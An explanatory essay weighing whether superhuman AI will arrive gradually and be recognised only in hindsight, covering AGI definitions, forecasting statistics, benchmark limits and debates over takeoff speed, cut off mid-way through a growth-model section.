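# Will superhuman AI be judged to have arrived gradually? The arguments, the evidence and the forecasts of when

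## The claim and the terms it uses

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that does about as well as people at most mental work. It is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed definition. Many AI researchers and company leaders expect human-level AI, and later AI that far surpasses people, to arrive over a period rather than on a single date. Some of them add that people will agree only in hindsight that it has arrived.

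Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, described the process in this way on 1 October 2024 at the company's developer conference in San Francisco (Simon Willison, *OpenAI DevDay 2024 live blog*, 2024). A colleague on stage recalled the old idea that people would go to sleep one night without AGI and wake up with it. According to the transcript in Latent Space's *Building AGI in Real Time* (2024), Altman answered that progress would be a "smooth exponential" and that "probably most people, looking back at history, won't agree" on when AI hit the milestone. He said the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, had once seemed to him a clear milestone, but it went by in a fuzzy period and nobody cared. An AI better at AI research than all of OpenAI would, however, feel to him like an important discontinuity, although he added that even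 this was probably the wrong way to think about it. In another interview that year, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, he said he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time".

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had made a similar point in March 2024 (the date given in Varanasi's *Here's how far we are from AGI*), though he is much more sceptical than Altman that human-level AI will come soon. "It's not going to be an event. It's going to be gradual progress," he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He was rejecting the idea, familiar from films, that somebody will discover the secret of intelligence and switch on a machine. He argued that human-level AI needs several abilities, including learning how the world works from video, remembering, reasoning and planning, and that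 researchers must develop each one and then get them all to work together. He expected superintelligence to come gradually too, starting with systems about as clever as a cat or a parrot and improving from there.

These statements leave room for three different claims:

1. Capability passes human level through many steps, none of which dwarfs the rest. This is gradual arrival. Its opposite, sudden arrival, means that one step or a very short period covers most of the distance from below human level to far above it.
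2. People alive at the time disagree about whether AI has crossed the threshold.
3. Later observers agree that it did, and date the crossing to a stretch of years. This is recognition in hindsight.

Each can be true while the others are false. If everyone agreed on one test in advance, AI could improve a little every month and still pass the test on a known day, with no dispute. A company could make most of the progress towards superhuman AI in one secret training run, and outsiders could argue for years about what it had built. Recognition in hindsight fails if later observers still disagree or decide that the threshold was never a sensible idea.

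Altman expected something like both of those failures. He said that people looking back would not agree on the date and would realise that the milestone was "a silly thing". He therefore holds the first two claims but doubts the third, at least about a precise date. Historians who split between 2025 and 2028 would still agree on a rough period. LeCun's remarks concern only capability. Helen Toner (2026), in *The term AGI is almost useless*, predicts that talk of "reaching AGI" will feel outdated within ten years, which would also leave later observers without a crossing they could put a date on.

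The software developer Charles Simon came close to making all three claims early on, in *If It Only Had a Brain* (INFORMS, 2023). He expected AGI to emerge gradually because companies can sell each new ability as soon as it works. He also expected abilities to advance unevenly, so nobody could say whether a system that passes graduate exams but cannot make a cup of coffee counts as generally intelligent. He thought people would argue about whether AGI had arrived for perhaps a decade after credible experts first said it had, until AI surpassed people in so many areas that the doubters would have to give in.

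In *Broad timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses an analogy to explain how people can agree that a threshold has been crossed without agreeing on when. Hikers climb towards a mountain peak that is above the clouds. A faint haze thickens until they can see only eight metres ahead, though no single step took them into the cloud. Then the haze thins, and eventually they all agree that they are above the cloud. Ord compares human-level AI to the cloud and superintelligence to the clear air above it. If the comparison holds, people may find it much easier to agree that superintelligence exists than that human-level AI does.

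### Human-level, superhuman, superintelligent

Definitions of AGI differ on whether AI must match people or beat them, and on which tasks count. LeCun avoids the term. In a talk recorded in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that human intelligence is itself quite specialised, so he prefers "advanced machine intelligence".

Superhuman AI does better than the best people, either in one field or across nearly all of them. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman only at arithmetic, while the first large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, were general but barely articulate. AI can therefore be superhuman in one field decades before it is human-level across most fields, and a system that is human-level on average will probably be superhuman at some things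 and poor at others.

Superintelligence is AI much better than the best people at virtually all mental tasks. The takeoff is the period between human-level AI and superintelligence. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. Two people can share a timeline for human-level AI but disagree about the takeoff, if one expects it to last a few months and the other several decades.

LeCun objects more fundamentally to any talk of levels, because he regards intelligence as a collection of skills with no single scale. He points out that orangutans are better than people at much of what it takes to survive in a forest. On that view, there is no single threshold for AI to cross. Forecasters usually deal with this by choosing a test for AI, such as whether it could do a given share of remote jobs, and forecasting when AI will pass it.

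### Gradual does not mean slow

OpenAI has adopted gradual arrival as a company position. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". Its *How we think about safety and alignment* explained that the company used to view AGI as a "discontinuous moment" and now sees it as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. OpenAI concluded that developers can learn how to make the next system safe by releasing the current one and watching what happens. Yet it also expected the transformation to begin within a few years, and thought the world after AGI would probably differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s.

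*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, by a writer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects to this combination. MIRI is a non-profit that warns of extinction from superintelligence. In AI forecasting, "continuous" usually means that new results fall on the trend that past data would have suggested. A change can be predictable in this way and still be too fast to manage. Some arithmetic shows why the objection is sound.

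Suppose that AI can complete tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and that this length doubles every four months. After *t* months the length in hours is

*h*(*t*) = 2^(*t*/4).

After one year AI can do a task of 8 hours, a working day. After two years the figure is 64 hours, after three it is 512 hours (about three months of work), and after four it is 4,096 hours (roughly two years of work). The curve never jumps, and anyone who had measured the first year could have predicted the fourth. If the doubling time were two months, the curve would be just as smooth, but it would reach 4,096 hours in two years. A jump would be one new model raising the figure from 8 hours to 512 overnight, which is six doublings, or two years of progress at the original pace.

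The same curve also shows why honest observers can disagree about whether one step is much larger than the rest. All twelve doublings are equal as multiples, but the twelfth adds 2,048 hours, more than the previous eleven combined. Progress looks steady to somebody who plots the multiples, while somebody waiting for AI to handle projects of a year or more sees almost nothing for three years and then a great deal at once.

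This matters because laws, contracts and safety commitments that wait for a recognised threshold may take effect too late. On the curve above, a government that needed two years to pass a law would face AI with 64 times the reach it had when drafting began. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that people who refuse to respond to an exponential "too early" will inevitably respond too late. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* raises the question of whether the whole field should slow down as it nears recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Such a slowdown would require somebody to judge that the point is near. From 2019, OpenAI's board could withdraw Microsoft's rights to its technology by declaring that OpenAI had achieved AGI. According to natlikethat's *Why there is no AGI*, the companies replaced that clause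 in April 2026 with a fixed date in 2032. So when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of an "AGI era" that September, he could add that no contractual trigger depended on the term, according to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan see less danger in missing the moment. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that a declaration of AGI should change nobody's plans, because AI takes decades to spread through an economy. But even they want early warning of recursive self-improvement, which is a reason to tie rules to specific, measurable abilities.

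### How to read a forecast

A forecast of a single year leaves out most of what the forecaster believes. A better forecast spreads 100% of the probability over the possible dates. The distribution below is invented, but it has a common shape, with a peak in the near future and a long tail.

| Date of arrival | Chance in that period | Chance by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6% | 6% |
| 2028 | 14% | 20% |
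| 2029 | 11% | 31% |
| 2030 | 7% | 38% |
| 2031 | 5% | 43% |
| 2032 | 4% | 47% |
| 2033 | 4% | 51% |
| 2034–2045 | 24% (2% a year) | 75% |
| 2046–2100 | 15% | 90% |
| After 2100 or never | 10% | 100% |

The median is the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%, here 2033. The quartiles are the dates by which it reaches 25% and 75%, here 2029 and 2045, so the forecaster sees a 50% chance that AI arrives between them. The mode, or most likely year, is 2028, five years before the median. The forecaster could truthfully call 2028 the most likely year while thinking there is an 80% chance that AI arrives later or never. The mode also depends on whether time is divided into years or decades. The 2030s have a 32% chance in total and the years 2027 to 2029 have 31%, so the most likely decade is the 2030s even though the most likely year is 2028.

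The peak comes early because delays add up. A commenter on Ord's essay compared this to planning a project. If the step-by-step plan takes four months, a sensible estimate is six, because something usually goes wrong and nobody knows in advance what.

Newspapers have mixed up statistics of this kind. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world from 2027 onwards. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, then had a median of 2028 for AGI, and his co-author Eli Lifland had a median of 2031. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median had moved to December 2030. The group complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that the *Washington Post* had compared the old most likely year with Kokotajlo's new median. Several papers, including the *Guardian* and the *Independent*, compared the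 old most likely year with the date that the group's new model gives when every input is at its median value, which can differ from the median forecast. Both comparisons made the change look bigger than it was. The group accepted part of the blame because it had not displayed its old medians prominently. Lifland later conceded in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that one could debate whether "most likely" in the scenario meant the median or the mode.

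Ord recommends planning for the whole distribution of possible arrival dates. Even the forecast of Kokotajlo, who is famous for expecting AI soon, was spread over many years when Ord wrote. It implied a 28% chance that transformative AI would arrive during the current US presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later.

Some forecasts assume a condition, such as no government deliberately slowing AI down. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 60% chance by the end of 2035 if there is no slowdown and 20% if there is one, and thinks a slowdown has a 30% chance. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%. The same beliefs therefore give a median date before the end of 2035 if there is no slowdown, but a median date after 2035 overall.

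The passage of time also adds a condition to a forecast. Suppose that 2030 ends without human-level AI and the forecaster in the table has learned nothing else. The remaining 62% of probability is rescaled to 100%, and the running total doesn't reach half until the end of 2042. The median is now nine years later, 2042 instead of 2033, though the forecaster's view of how AI develops hasn't changed.

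## Why the arrival might be recognised only in hindsight

A forecaster can put a date on human-level AI only after choosing a test for it. The argument for recognition in hindsight is that people will not settle on a test in time, or will miss the moment when AI passes it. It has six premises:

1. AI passes people at different tasks in different years.
2. "Human-level" is a vague word, so no single improvement takes AI across the line.
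3. No definition has general acceptance.
4. People stop counting a task as intelligence once machines can do it.
5. Tests stop working near the top of the scale, and people struggle to grade work better than their own.
6. Companies use their strongest models privately before releasing them, and the economy changes later still.

### Different abilities, different years

Researchers call AI's abilities "jagged" because a model can answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks much the same. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes this pattern in office work. Unevenness between whole fields matters more for dating the arrival. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) concludes that AGI has no clear finish line because the abilities involved will not all emerge together.

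An invented example shows how much depends on where people draw the line. Suppose that human-level AI consists of ten abilities, and that AI passes the best humans at them in these years:

| Abilities passed so far | Year | Standard met for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1997 | "Any" |
| 2 | 2016 | |
| 3 | 2024 | |
| 4 | 2025 | |
| 6 | 2026 | "Half" |
| 7 | 2027 | |
| 8 | 2029 | |
| 9 | 2032 | "Nine in ten" |
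| 10 | 2040 | "All" |

Four people could agree on every fact in this table and still date the arrival of human-level AI up to 43 years apart. Few would accept "any", because a machine with only one of the abilities is a specialist, but "half" (2026) and "all" (2040) are still 14 years apart. Between those dates, people would disagree about whether human-level AI exists. From 2040, when AI meets the strictest standard, they would agree that it exists but still disagree about when it arrived. The dates also depend on which abilities are listed. If the last ability is physical and somebody removes it for that reason, "all" moves from 2040 to 2032.

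But the missing abilities might arrive in quick succession. The writer Benjamin Todd suggests in *Do we already have AGI?* that AI able to automate AI research could lead to fully general AI soon afterwards. If AI in the example could automate AI research in 2027, and the last three abilities followed within a year, the dispute would last two years instead of fourteen. The first premise doesn't rule this out. Uneven progress produces a long dispute only if the weakest abilities lag by years.

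### "Human-level" is vague in the way "heap" is

The sorites paradox starts from the premises that one grain of sand is not a heap and that adding one grain to something that isn't a heap never turns it into one. Applying the second premise repeatedly leads to the conclusion that no amount of sand is a heap. Historians usually credit the paradox to the Greek philosopher Eubulides of Miletus in the fourth century BC.

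The version for AI starts with a list of a thousand tasks. A system that matches people on none of them is not human-level. If a system that matches people on *n* of them is not human-level, then surely one that matches them on *n* + 1 isn't either. So a system that matches people on all thousand is not human-level, which is absurd.

Philosophers disagree about which step to reject. Epistemicists think that AI becomes human-level at an exact number of tasks, but that nobody can know the number. Supervaluationists count a statement as true only if it is true wherever one could reasonably draw the line. If any line from "half" to "all" is reasonable in the ten-abilities example, then on their view "AI is human-level" is false before 2026, true from 2040, and neither in between. On either theory, an observer in 2030 could not settle the question by studying the AI more closely.

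Vague words rarely cause much trouble, though. Legislators set an exact age for adulthood without claiming that people change overnight. Todd accepts that any cut-off for AGI is arbitrary, since AI can always do slightly more tasks or do them slightly better, but he thinks human level is the natural place to put it. An AI narrower than people remains a tool that makes them more productive, while one that could do almost everything they do would be more like an addition to the workforce. A vague threshold can also be crossed suddenly, as when a lorry tips out a whole heap at once.

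Vagueness therefore creates a grey zone, but it doesn't determine how long AI spends there. Suppose reasonable people place the threshold for human-level AI somewhere between handling tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours and handling tasks that take 2,000. That is a fifty-fold range, or about 5.6 doublings. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, AI crosses the zone in just under two years. If it doubles every two months, the crossing takes about eleven months. A single model that improved fifty-fold on its predecessor would cross it on the day of its release. The heap paradox gives a reason to expect a blurred crossing, but it can't by itself explain why people would argue about it for a decade.

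### Three attempts at a definition

The best-known framework replaces the single line with a series of levels. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), written at Google DeepMind, rates a system by how well it does tasks (performance) and how many it does that well (generality). It rates what a system can do, even if the system has not been deployed. How the system does it doesn't matter, so consciousness is irrelevant. The framework leaves out physical tasks but includes learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.

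A "competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. The thresholds for "expert" and "exceptional" are the 90th and 99th percentiles, and superintelligence outperforms everyone. The comparison is always with people who have the relevant skill, such as literate, fluent adults for written English. Morris and colleagues think that "competent" fits most earlier ideas of AGI. OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", fits better two levels higher, at "exceptional". Two people could therefore use this framework and disagree about which level counts as AGI.

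The framework also lacks a defined test. Morris and colleagues did not list the tasks, and they hesitated to set the share that AI must pass, though they expected it to be very high and probably below 100%. In the invented example, requiring AI to pass all the tasks rather than nine in ten delays the arrival by eight years. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a critique by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who objected that the framework treats generality as all or nothing and proposed five levels of it.

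*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems on ten abilities, each worth 10%, and a total of 100% counts as AGI. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of research on human test results. Each ability is divided into smaller tests. Long-term memory storage, for example, has 4% for learning associations, 3% for remembering things like stories and films, and 3% for exact recall.

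| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

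The total score is easy to follow but can mislead. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the ten scores equally is only one reasonable choice, and that an AI could score 90% overall while having a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, showed how much the answer depends on the method of averaging. If *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the ten scores, each as a percentage of its maximum, the general formula is

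*M*(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*).

When *p* is 1, the score is the ordinary average, so strengths make up for weaknesses. As *p* falls, weak abilities lower the score more. GPT-5 gets 58% at *p* = 1 (a point more than the original total), 16% from the geometric mean, which is the limit as *p* approaches 0, and 0% at *p* = −1. Fourati prefers to average the results from *p* = −1 to 1, which gives 24%. The 16% is a little artificial because he had to replace GPT-5's zero for memory storage with a tiny positive number. Otherwise, the geometric mean would have been zero.

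He also imagined a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% instead of 0% on memory storage and is otherwise identical. Using the scores in the table, this change raises the ordinary average from 57% to 60% and the geometric mean from 0% to about 54%. Whether the improvement looks gradual or sudden therefore depends on which average is used.

Google DeepMind's successor to the levels framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also uses ten abilities, including attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking). It proposes reporting the percentage of people that an AI outperforms on each ability, rather than combining the abilities into one score. The tests would be private, and an independent party would audit them. This is still a plan. The paper's profiles are of imaginary systems, and it reports that good tests of learning,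 attention, metacognition and social cognition were largely missing.

| Framework | Whom AI must match | When AI counts as human-level |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | The median adult who has the skill | "Competent" on most cognitive tasks, share left open |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | 100% across ten equally weighted abilities |
| Burnell and colleagues | A representative sample of adults with at least secondary education | No single threshold |

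A natural threshold for the newest framework would be beating the median on all ten abilities, but many ordinary adults would fail that test of "human-level" intelligence. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would pass. The true share is higher because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human yardsticks altogether, arguing that a definition aimed only at matching humanity is not general.

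Definitions will agree while AI is below all their thresholds and again once it is above them all, but they can disagree in between. Todd's comparison in early 2026, which concluded that AI met none of four prominent definitions, is therefore weak evidence that they agree in practice. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that the claim passed one type of definition and failed three. He left a fifth, the economic type, undecided because there was too little evidence about AI replacing workers. He did all the scoring himself, so the exact verdicts are not very reliable, but they show that the definitions already disagree.

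### When machines succeed, people change the standard

The computer scientist Larry Tesler joked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. In what is known as the AI effect, a task seems to need intelligence until a machine does it, and then it seems like mere computation. If this continues, people will deny that AI is human-level until it can do almost everything humans can. According to a prediction in IEEE Spectrum, they will cite AI's continuing mistakes as proof that it isn't really intelligent.

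In September 2026 the consultancy Forrester accused the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus of moving the goalposts, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Marcus co-wrote the 2025 definition with 32 others, but after the head of Nvidia announced that AGI had arrived, he pointed to ten harder requirements from a bet he had made. The accusation isn't quite fair, because Morris and colleagues record that Marcus was already proposing hard tests in 2022, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs.

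Changing a standard can also be the right response to evidence. Chess programs won by searching through huge numbers of positions, a skill of little use elsewhere, so people had good reason to conclude that chess was a poor test of general intelligence. Standards have sometimes become easier, too. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that could grease a car. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI dropped physical work when it became clear that machines would continue to do it badly. Jasmine Sun's *agi (disambiguation)* traces a general drift towards practical, achievable definitions.

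The AI effect is therefore weaker support for late recognition than it first appears. Because standards move in both directions, though, the judged date of arrival can still change. If people in 2040 have a looser standard than people today, they may decide that AI became human-level years before most people at the time acknowledged it. If their standard is stricter, they may reject an announcement that many people accepted.

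### Grading work that people cannot do

A test saturates when the best systems score close to full marks. After that, it can't show which of them is better, or by how much. A harder test helps only if somebody knows the right answers.

Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, uses chess to show why experts may be unable to grade a superhuman system. In 1970, grandmasters' grades of a computer's moves would have matched its strength well. By the late 1990s they would not have, because the moves grandmasters preferred were no longer always the ones that won. Chess programs can still be ranked without human opinion by playing each other, but medical systems have no such contest. A medical system might detect a cancer that no doctor can see on the scan, and the examiners would mark it wrong.

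Suppose the experts who wrote the answer key for a diagnostic test were right about 90% of the patients. A system that is always right will match the key 90% of the time, while a less accurate system that has learned to copy the experts, mistakes included, will score 100%.

This difficulty does not affect every field. Finding a mathematical proof can be much harder than checking one, and by September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was producing proofs that a computer could verify, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026). Accident counts can show whether a driverless car is safer than a person. In such fields people may recognise superhuman AI almost at once.

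When people can only check an AI's answer against later events, they can't recognise superhuman ability until then. A doctor might confirm the invisible cancer a year later, if anyone looked back at the scan. Treatments are even harder to check because, as Manheim points out, doctors would refuse a prescription that seemed wrong to them, so nobody would learn that it would have worked. The fifth premise therefore holds much more for work that relies heavily on judgement than for mathematics. It also strengthens the first premise, because AI will reach superhuman ability in different fields in different years, and people will also recognise it in different years.

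### Private models and slow economies

A company can use a model for months before outsiders see it. Sun predicts that some company will declare it has reached AGI and that people will argue on social media about whether it counts, more fiercely if the model is for internal use only. But secrecy has limits. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan note that hundreds of thousands of people have the relevant technical skills and that knowledge of how to build models spreads quickly. They also think companies have enormous incentives to declare a system AGI. These incentives make a long silence unlikely, but they also give outsiders a reason to doubt the announcement. Private use seems more likely to delay recognition by months than by decades.

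Economic effects, the core of Kapoor and Narayanan's essay, could take much longer. The two contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a real milestone because an explosion left no doubt that it worked and its use changed the world immediately. They expect neither to be true of AGI.

They sort definitions of AGI into three types and find a fault in each:

- Some depend on AI's effects, such as outperforming people at most valuable work. No laboratory test can establish this, because it also depends on what people allow AI to do. An AI cannot replace a medical researcher if society won't let it run experiments on patients.
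- Others require humanlike understanding or reasoning inside the machine. Researchers can't observe this directly, and AI keeps passing behavioural tests such as the Turing test without it.
- The commonest type relies on test scores. Developers can raise these without making AI more useful.

They also describe a much better version of o3, OpenAI's then newly released model. It could find any web page it needed and run any code it could download, so it would be superhuman at chess by downloading a chess program. It would arguably meet some definitions of AGI, but it could not learn from experience without further training and would probably fail badly at many real jobs.

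Businesses would need to build products around such a system, retrain staff and reorganise work. Electricity and computing took decades to spread in this way. The paper also distinguishes capability, which belongs to the AI, from power, which people give it by connecting it to the world. A new model's eventual effects are therefore undecided on the day of its release. The paper concludes that anyone who defines "AGI" as "AI that transforms the world" can apply the label only in retrospect.

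Todd disagrees about the economy. He argues that earlier technologies kept growth in rich countries at around 2% a year, but that AI able to do almost everything people do might speed growth up, as the Industrial Revolution did. A break in the growth figures would be visible to everyone. But the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy expects AGI to blend into existing growth so smoothly that nobody will find the turning point even afterwards, according to *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026), a Chinese essay on what would count as AGI's arrival.

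Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is convincing about the label "AGI", but less convincing in its claim that no threshold matters. An AI that can attack computer networks at expert level is dangerous even before businesses adopt it. *Superintelligence Strategy* also finds "AGI" too vague to guide policy, but it singles out advanced cyberattack, expert virology and fully autonomous AI research as abilities that governments should watch for. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they could be wrong about self-improving AI and that it might have some sudden effects.

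### Would a definition fixed in advance solve the problem?

A precise test chosen in advance would put a date on the arrival, as forecasting questions do, but people would also have to accept that it measures the right thing. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. That test is precise, but Hendrycks and colleagues reject it because narrow products such as the iPhone also earn billions.

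The details of a test may also matter more than its designers expect. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up of ARC-AGI-3, which puts AI into unfamiliar environments without instructions, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. If the agreed pass mark had been 90%, the model would have failed in one set-up and passed in the other, and both sides could have claimed to be right. Results also depend on the required success rate. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 Astra could work alone for 12 hours if a 50% success rate was good enough, but for only 70 minutes at 80%.

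Developers can also train for a fixed test, and nobody can list in advance everything a general intelligence should be able to do. Morris and colleagues therefore want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. This makes the test harder to game, but it leaves no fixed standard for deciding when AI has arrived. A better solution is to choose several narrow tests for particular purposes, such as whether AI can automate a company's coding. These would give clear dates for the events that matter most, though they would not settle the argument about what counts as "human-level".

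### Would a powerful enough system be unmistakable?

Huxiu argues that disagreement over whether AGI has arrived is evidence that it has not, because its true arrival would end the dispute. The arrival of superintelligence probably would end it, as in Ord's analogy of hikers who all agree that they are above the cloud. *Superintelligence Strategy* also keeps "superintelligence" as a usable term.

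The argument shows less about human-level AI than it seems to, because it equates the threshold with the point at which nobody can reasonably object. In the ten-abilities example, the dispute ends in 2040, so Huxiu's rule would date human-level AI to 2040, even though AI had passed the best humans at nine of the ten abilities eight years earlier. Superintelligence could be unmistakable when it arrives, and people could still recognise only in hindsight that human-level AI had come before it. The arrival of superintelligence might even prompt that recognition.

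How long recognition takes depends on the speed of the takeoff. If superintelligence followed human-level AI within a few months, "in hindsight" would mean a few months later, and historians might treat the two arrivals as one event.

### Agreement may never form

The strongest objection accepts nearly all of the argument but denies that people will eventually agree that superhuman AI has arrived. The philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", such as art and democracy, whose proper use people dispute endlessly because calling something art or a democracy praises it as well as describing it. Aguilera Briones argues that "intelligence" shares several features of such concepts. People who measure economic output, breadth of ability and speed of learning are measuring different things, and better AI won't settle which one they should value. The psychologist Anna Ivanova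 told IEEE Spectrum about a panel on which one speaker said that AGI might never happen and another said that it already had. Alison Gopnik, also a psychologist, rejects the concept itself. She told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural, so no future AI could change her answer.

However, broad agreement does not need everybody, or a shared definition. People with different standards can all agree that human-level AI has arrived once AI meets every one of those standards. They cannot all agree if some of them hold a standard that AI can never be shown to meet. Suppose that some people add an eleventh requirement to the invented list, that AI must understand the world as humans do, and that no experiment can settle whether it does. "Half" now means six of eleven, which still gives 2026. "Nine in ten" means ten of eleven and moves from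 2032 to 2040, while "all" has no date. Whether later generations agree that human-level AI arrived will then depend on how many of them insist on the eleventh requirement.

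## Whether AI that improves AI would make the arrival sudden

How long people argue about human-level AI depends partly on how soon superintelligence follows it. The best-known argument for expecting a short gap comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

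Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the explosion requires the process to repeat, with the first machine designing a second and the second a third. Good's premises cover only the first step. They don't establish how much better each machine is than the last, or how long it takes to build. If the first redesign improved the machine by 10 points on some scale, and each later redesign added half as much as the one before, the total improvement would never reach 20 points. If every redesign took ten years, the explosion would take many decades.

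### Slow, moderate and fast takeoffs

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). A takeoff runs from human-level AI to superintelligence, and people are likely to disagree about when human-level AI arrived. If superintelligence arrived at the end of 2030, the takeoff would have lasted four years for someone who dated human-level AI to the end of 2026, but six months for someone who dated it to mid-2030.

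The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test in 2018 that avoids this problem because it measures only the economy. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles over a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and the world economy now grows at roughly 3%. Here are two invented paths:

| Year | Growth on path A | Growth on path B |
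|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 2 | 10% | 3% |
| 3 | 20% | 4% |
| 4 | 30% | 5% |
| 5 | 45% | 8% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

On path A, output grows to about 2.5 times its starting level between the start of year 2 and the end of year 5, so the takeoff is slow. On path B, it rises by 21% over the same four years, so the takeoff is fast. Even the "slow" path goes from ordinary growth to a doubling within five years, which the world economy has never done.

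Christiano expected something like path A. He thought that before AI can speed up AI research dramatically, a slightly worse system will speed it up modestly, and an even earlier one a little. Companies will start using each system when it becomes worth using, so he expected the world to change a great deal before the most powerful systems exist.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued against this in a long exchange that MIRI published in 2021. His main example was human evolution. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzees' and have much the same layout, yet only humans have built rockets and walked on the Moon. He concluded that a modest change to a mind can make an enormous difference to what it can do. Christiano had already answered this argument in 2018. He said that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so it left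 large and easy improvements unused. AI companies are trying to build useful systems, so they should find such improvements early. This reply is good if progress comes mainly from spending and effort, but weaker if progress depends on an insight that everybody has missed.

Yudkowsky also doubted that people would see any warning in the economy. He expected regulation and slow institutions to keep AI from doubling world output until much more powerful systems existed. If he is right, a takeoff could count as fast on Christiano's test even if AI itself had improved steadily.

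In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor. Physicists built the reactor layer by layer. Below a critical size, every chain reaction in it died out, but one more layer of the same kind produced a reaction that kept growing. Steady work on AI could likewise have a sudden effect if it crossed a threshold at which the improvements sustained themselves.

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, a 2016 preprint, concludes that AI could plausibly become a dominant actor within days or weeks. It argues that nobody has found a minimum time for reaching superhuman ability, but that is not evidence that the time would be short. To the objection that the world is too unpredictable for even a superintelligence to do much, it replies that people are nowhere near the limits of prediction. In one forecasting tournament, the best participants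 were as accurate about events 300 days away as the others were about events 100 days away. The preprint also notes that people become expert only where they get good feedback, as weather forecasters do and intelligence analysts often do not. An AI that had to wait for similar feedback would improve at different speeds in different fields.

### The growth model

Recent work replaces Good's verbal argument with a model that the economist Charles Jones developed in 1995 to explain technological progress. Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured for example by how much work it can do on a fixed number of chips. Let *E* be the amount of research effort. The speed at which the software improves is

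d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ.

The exponent λ (lambda) is the return to research effort. If it is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

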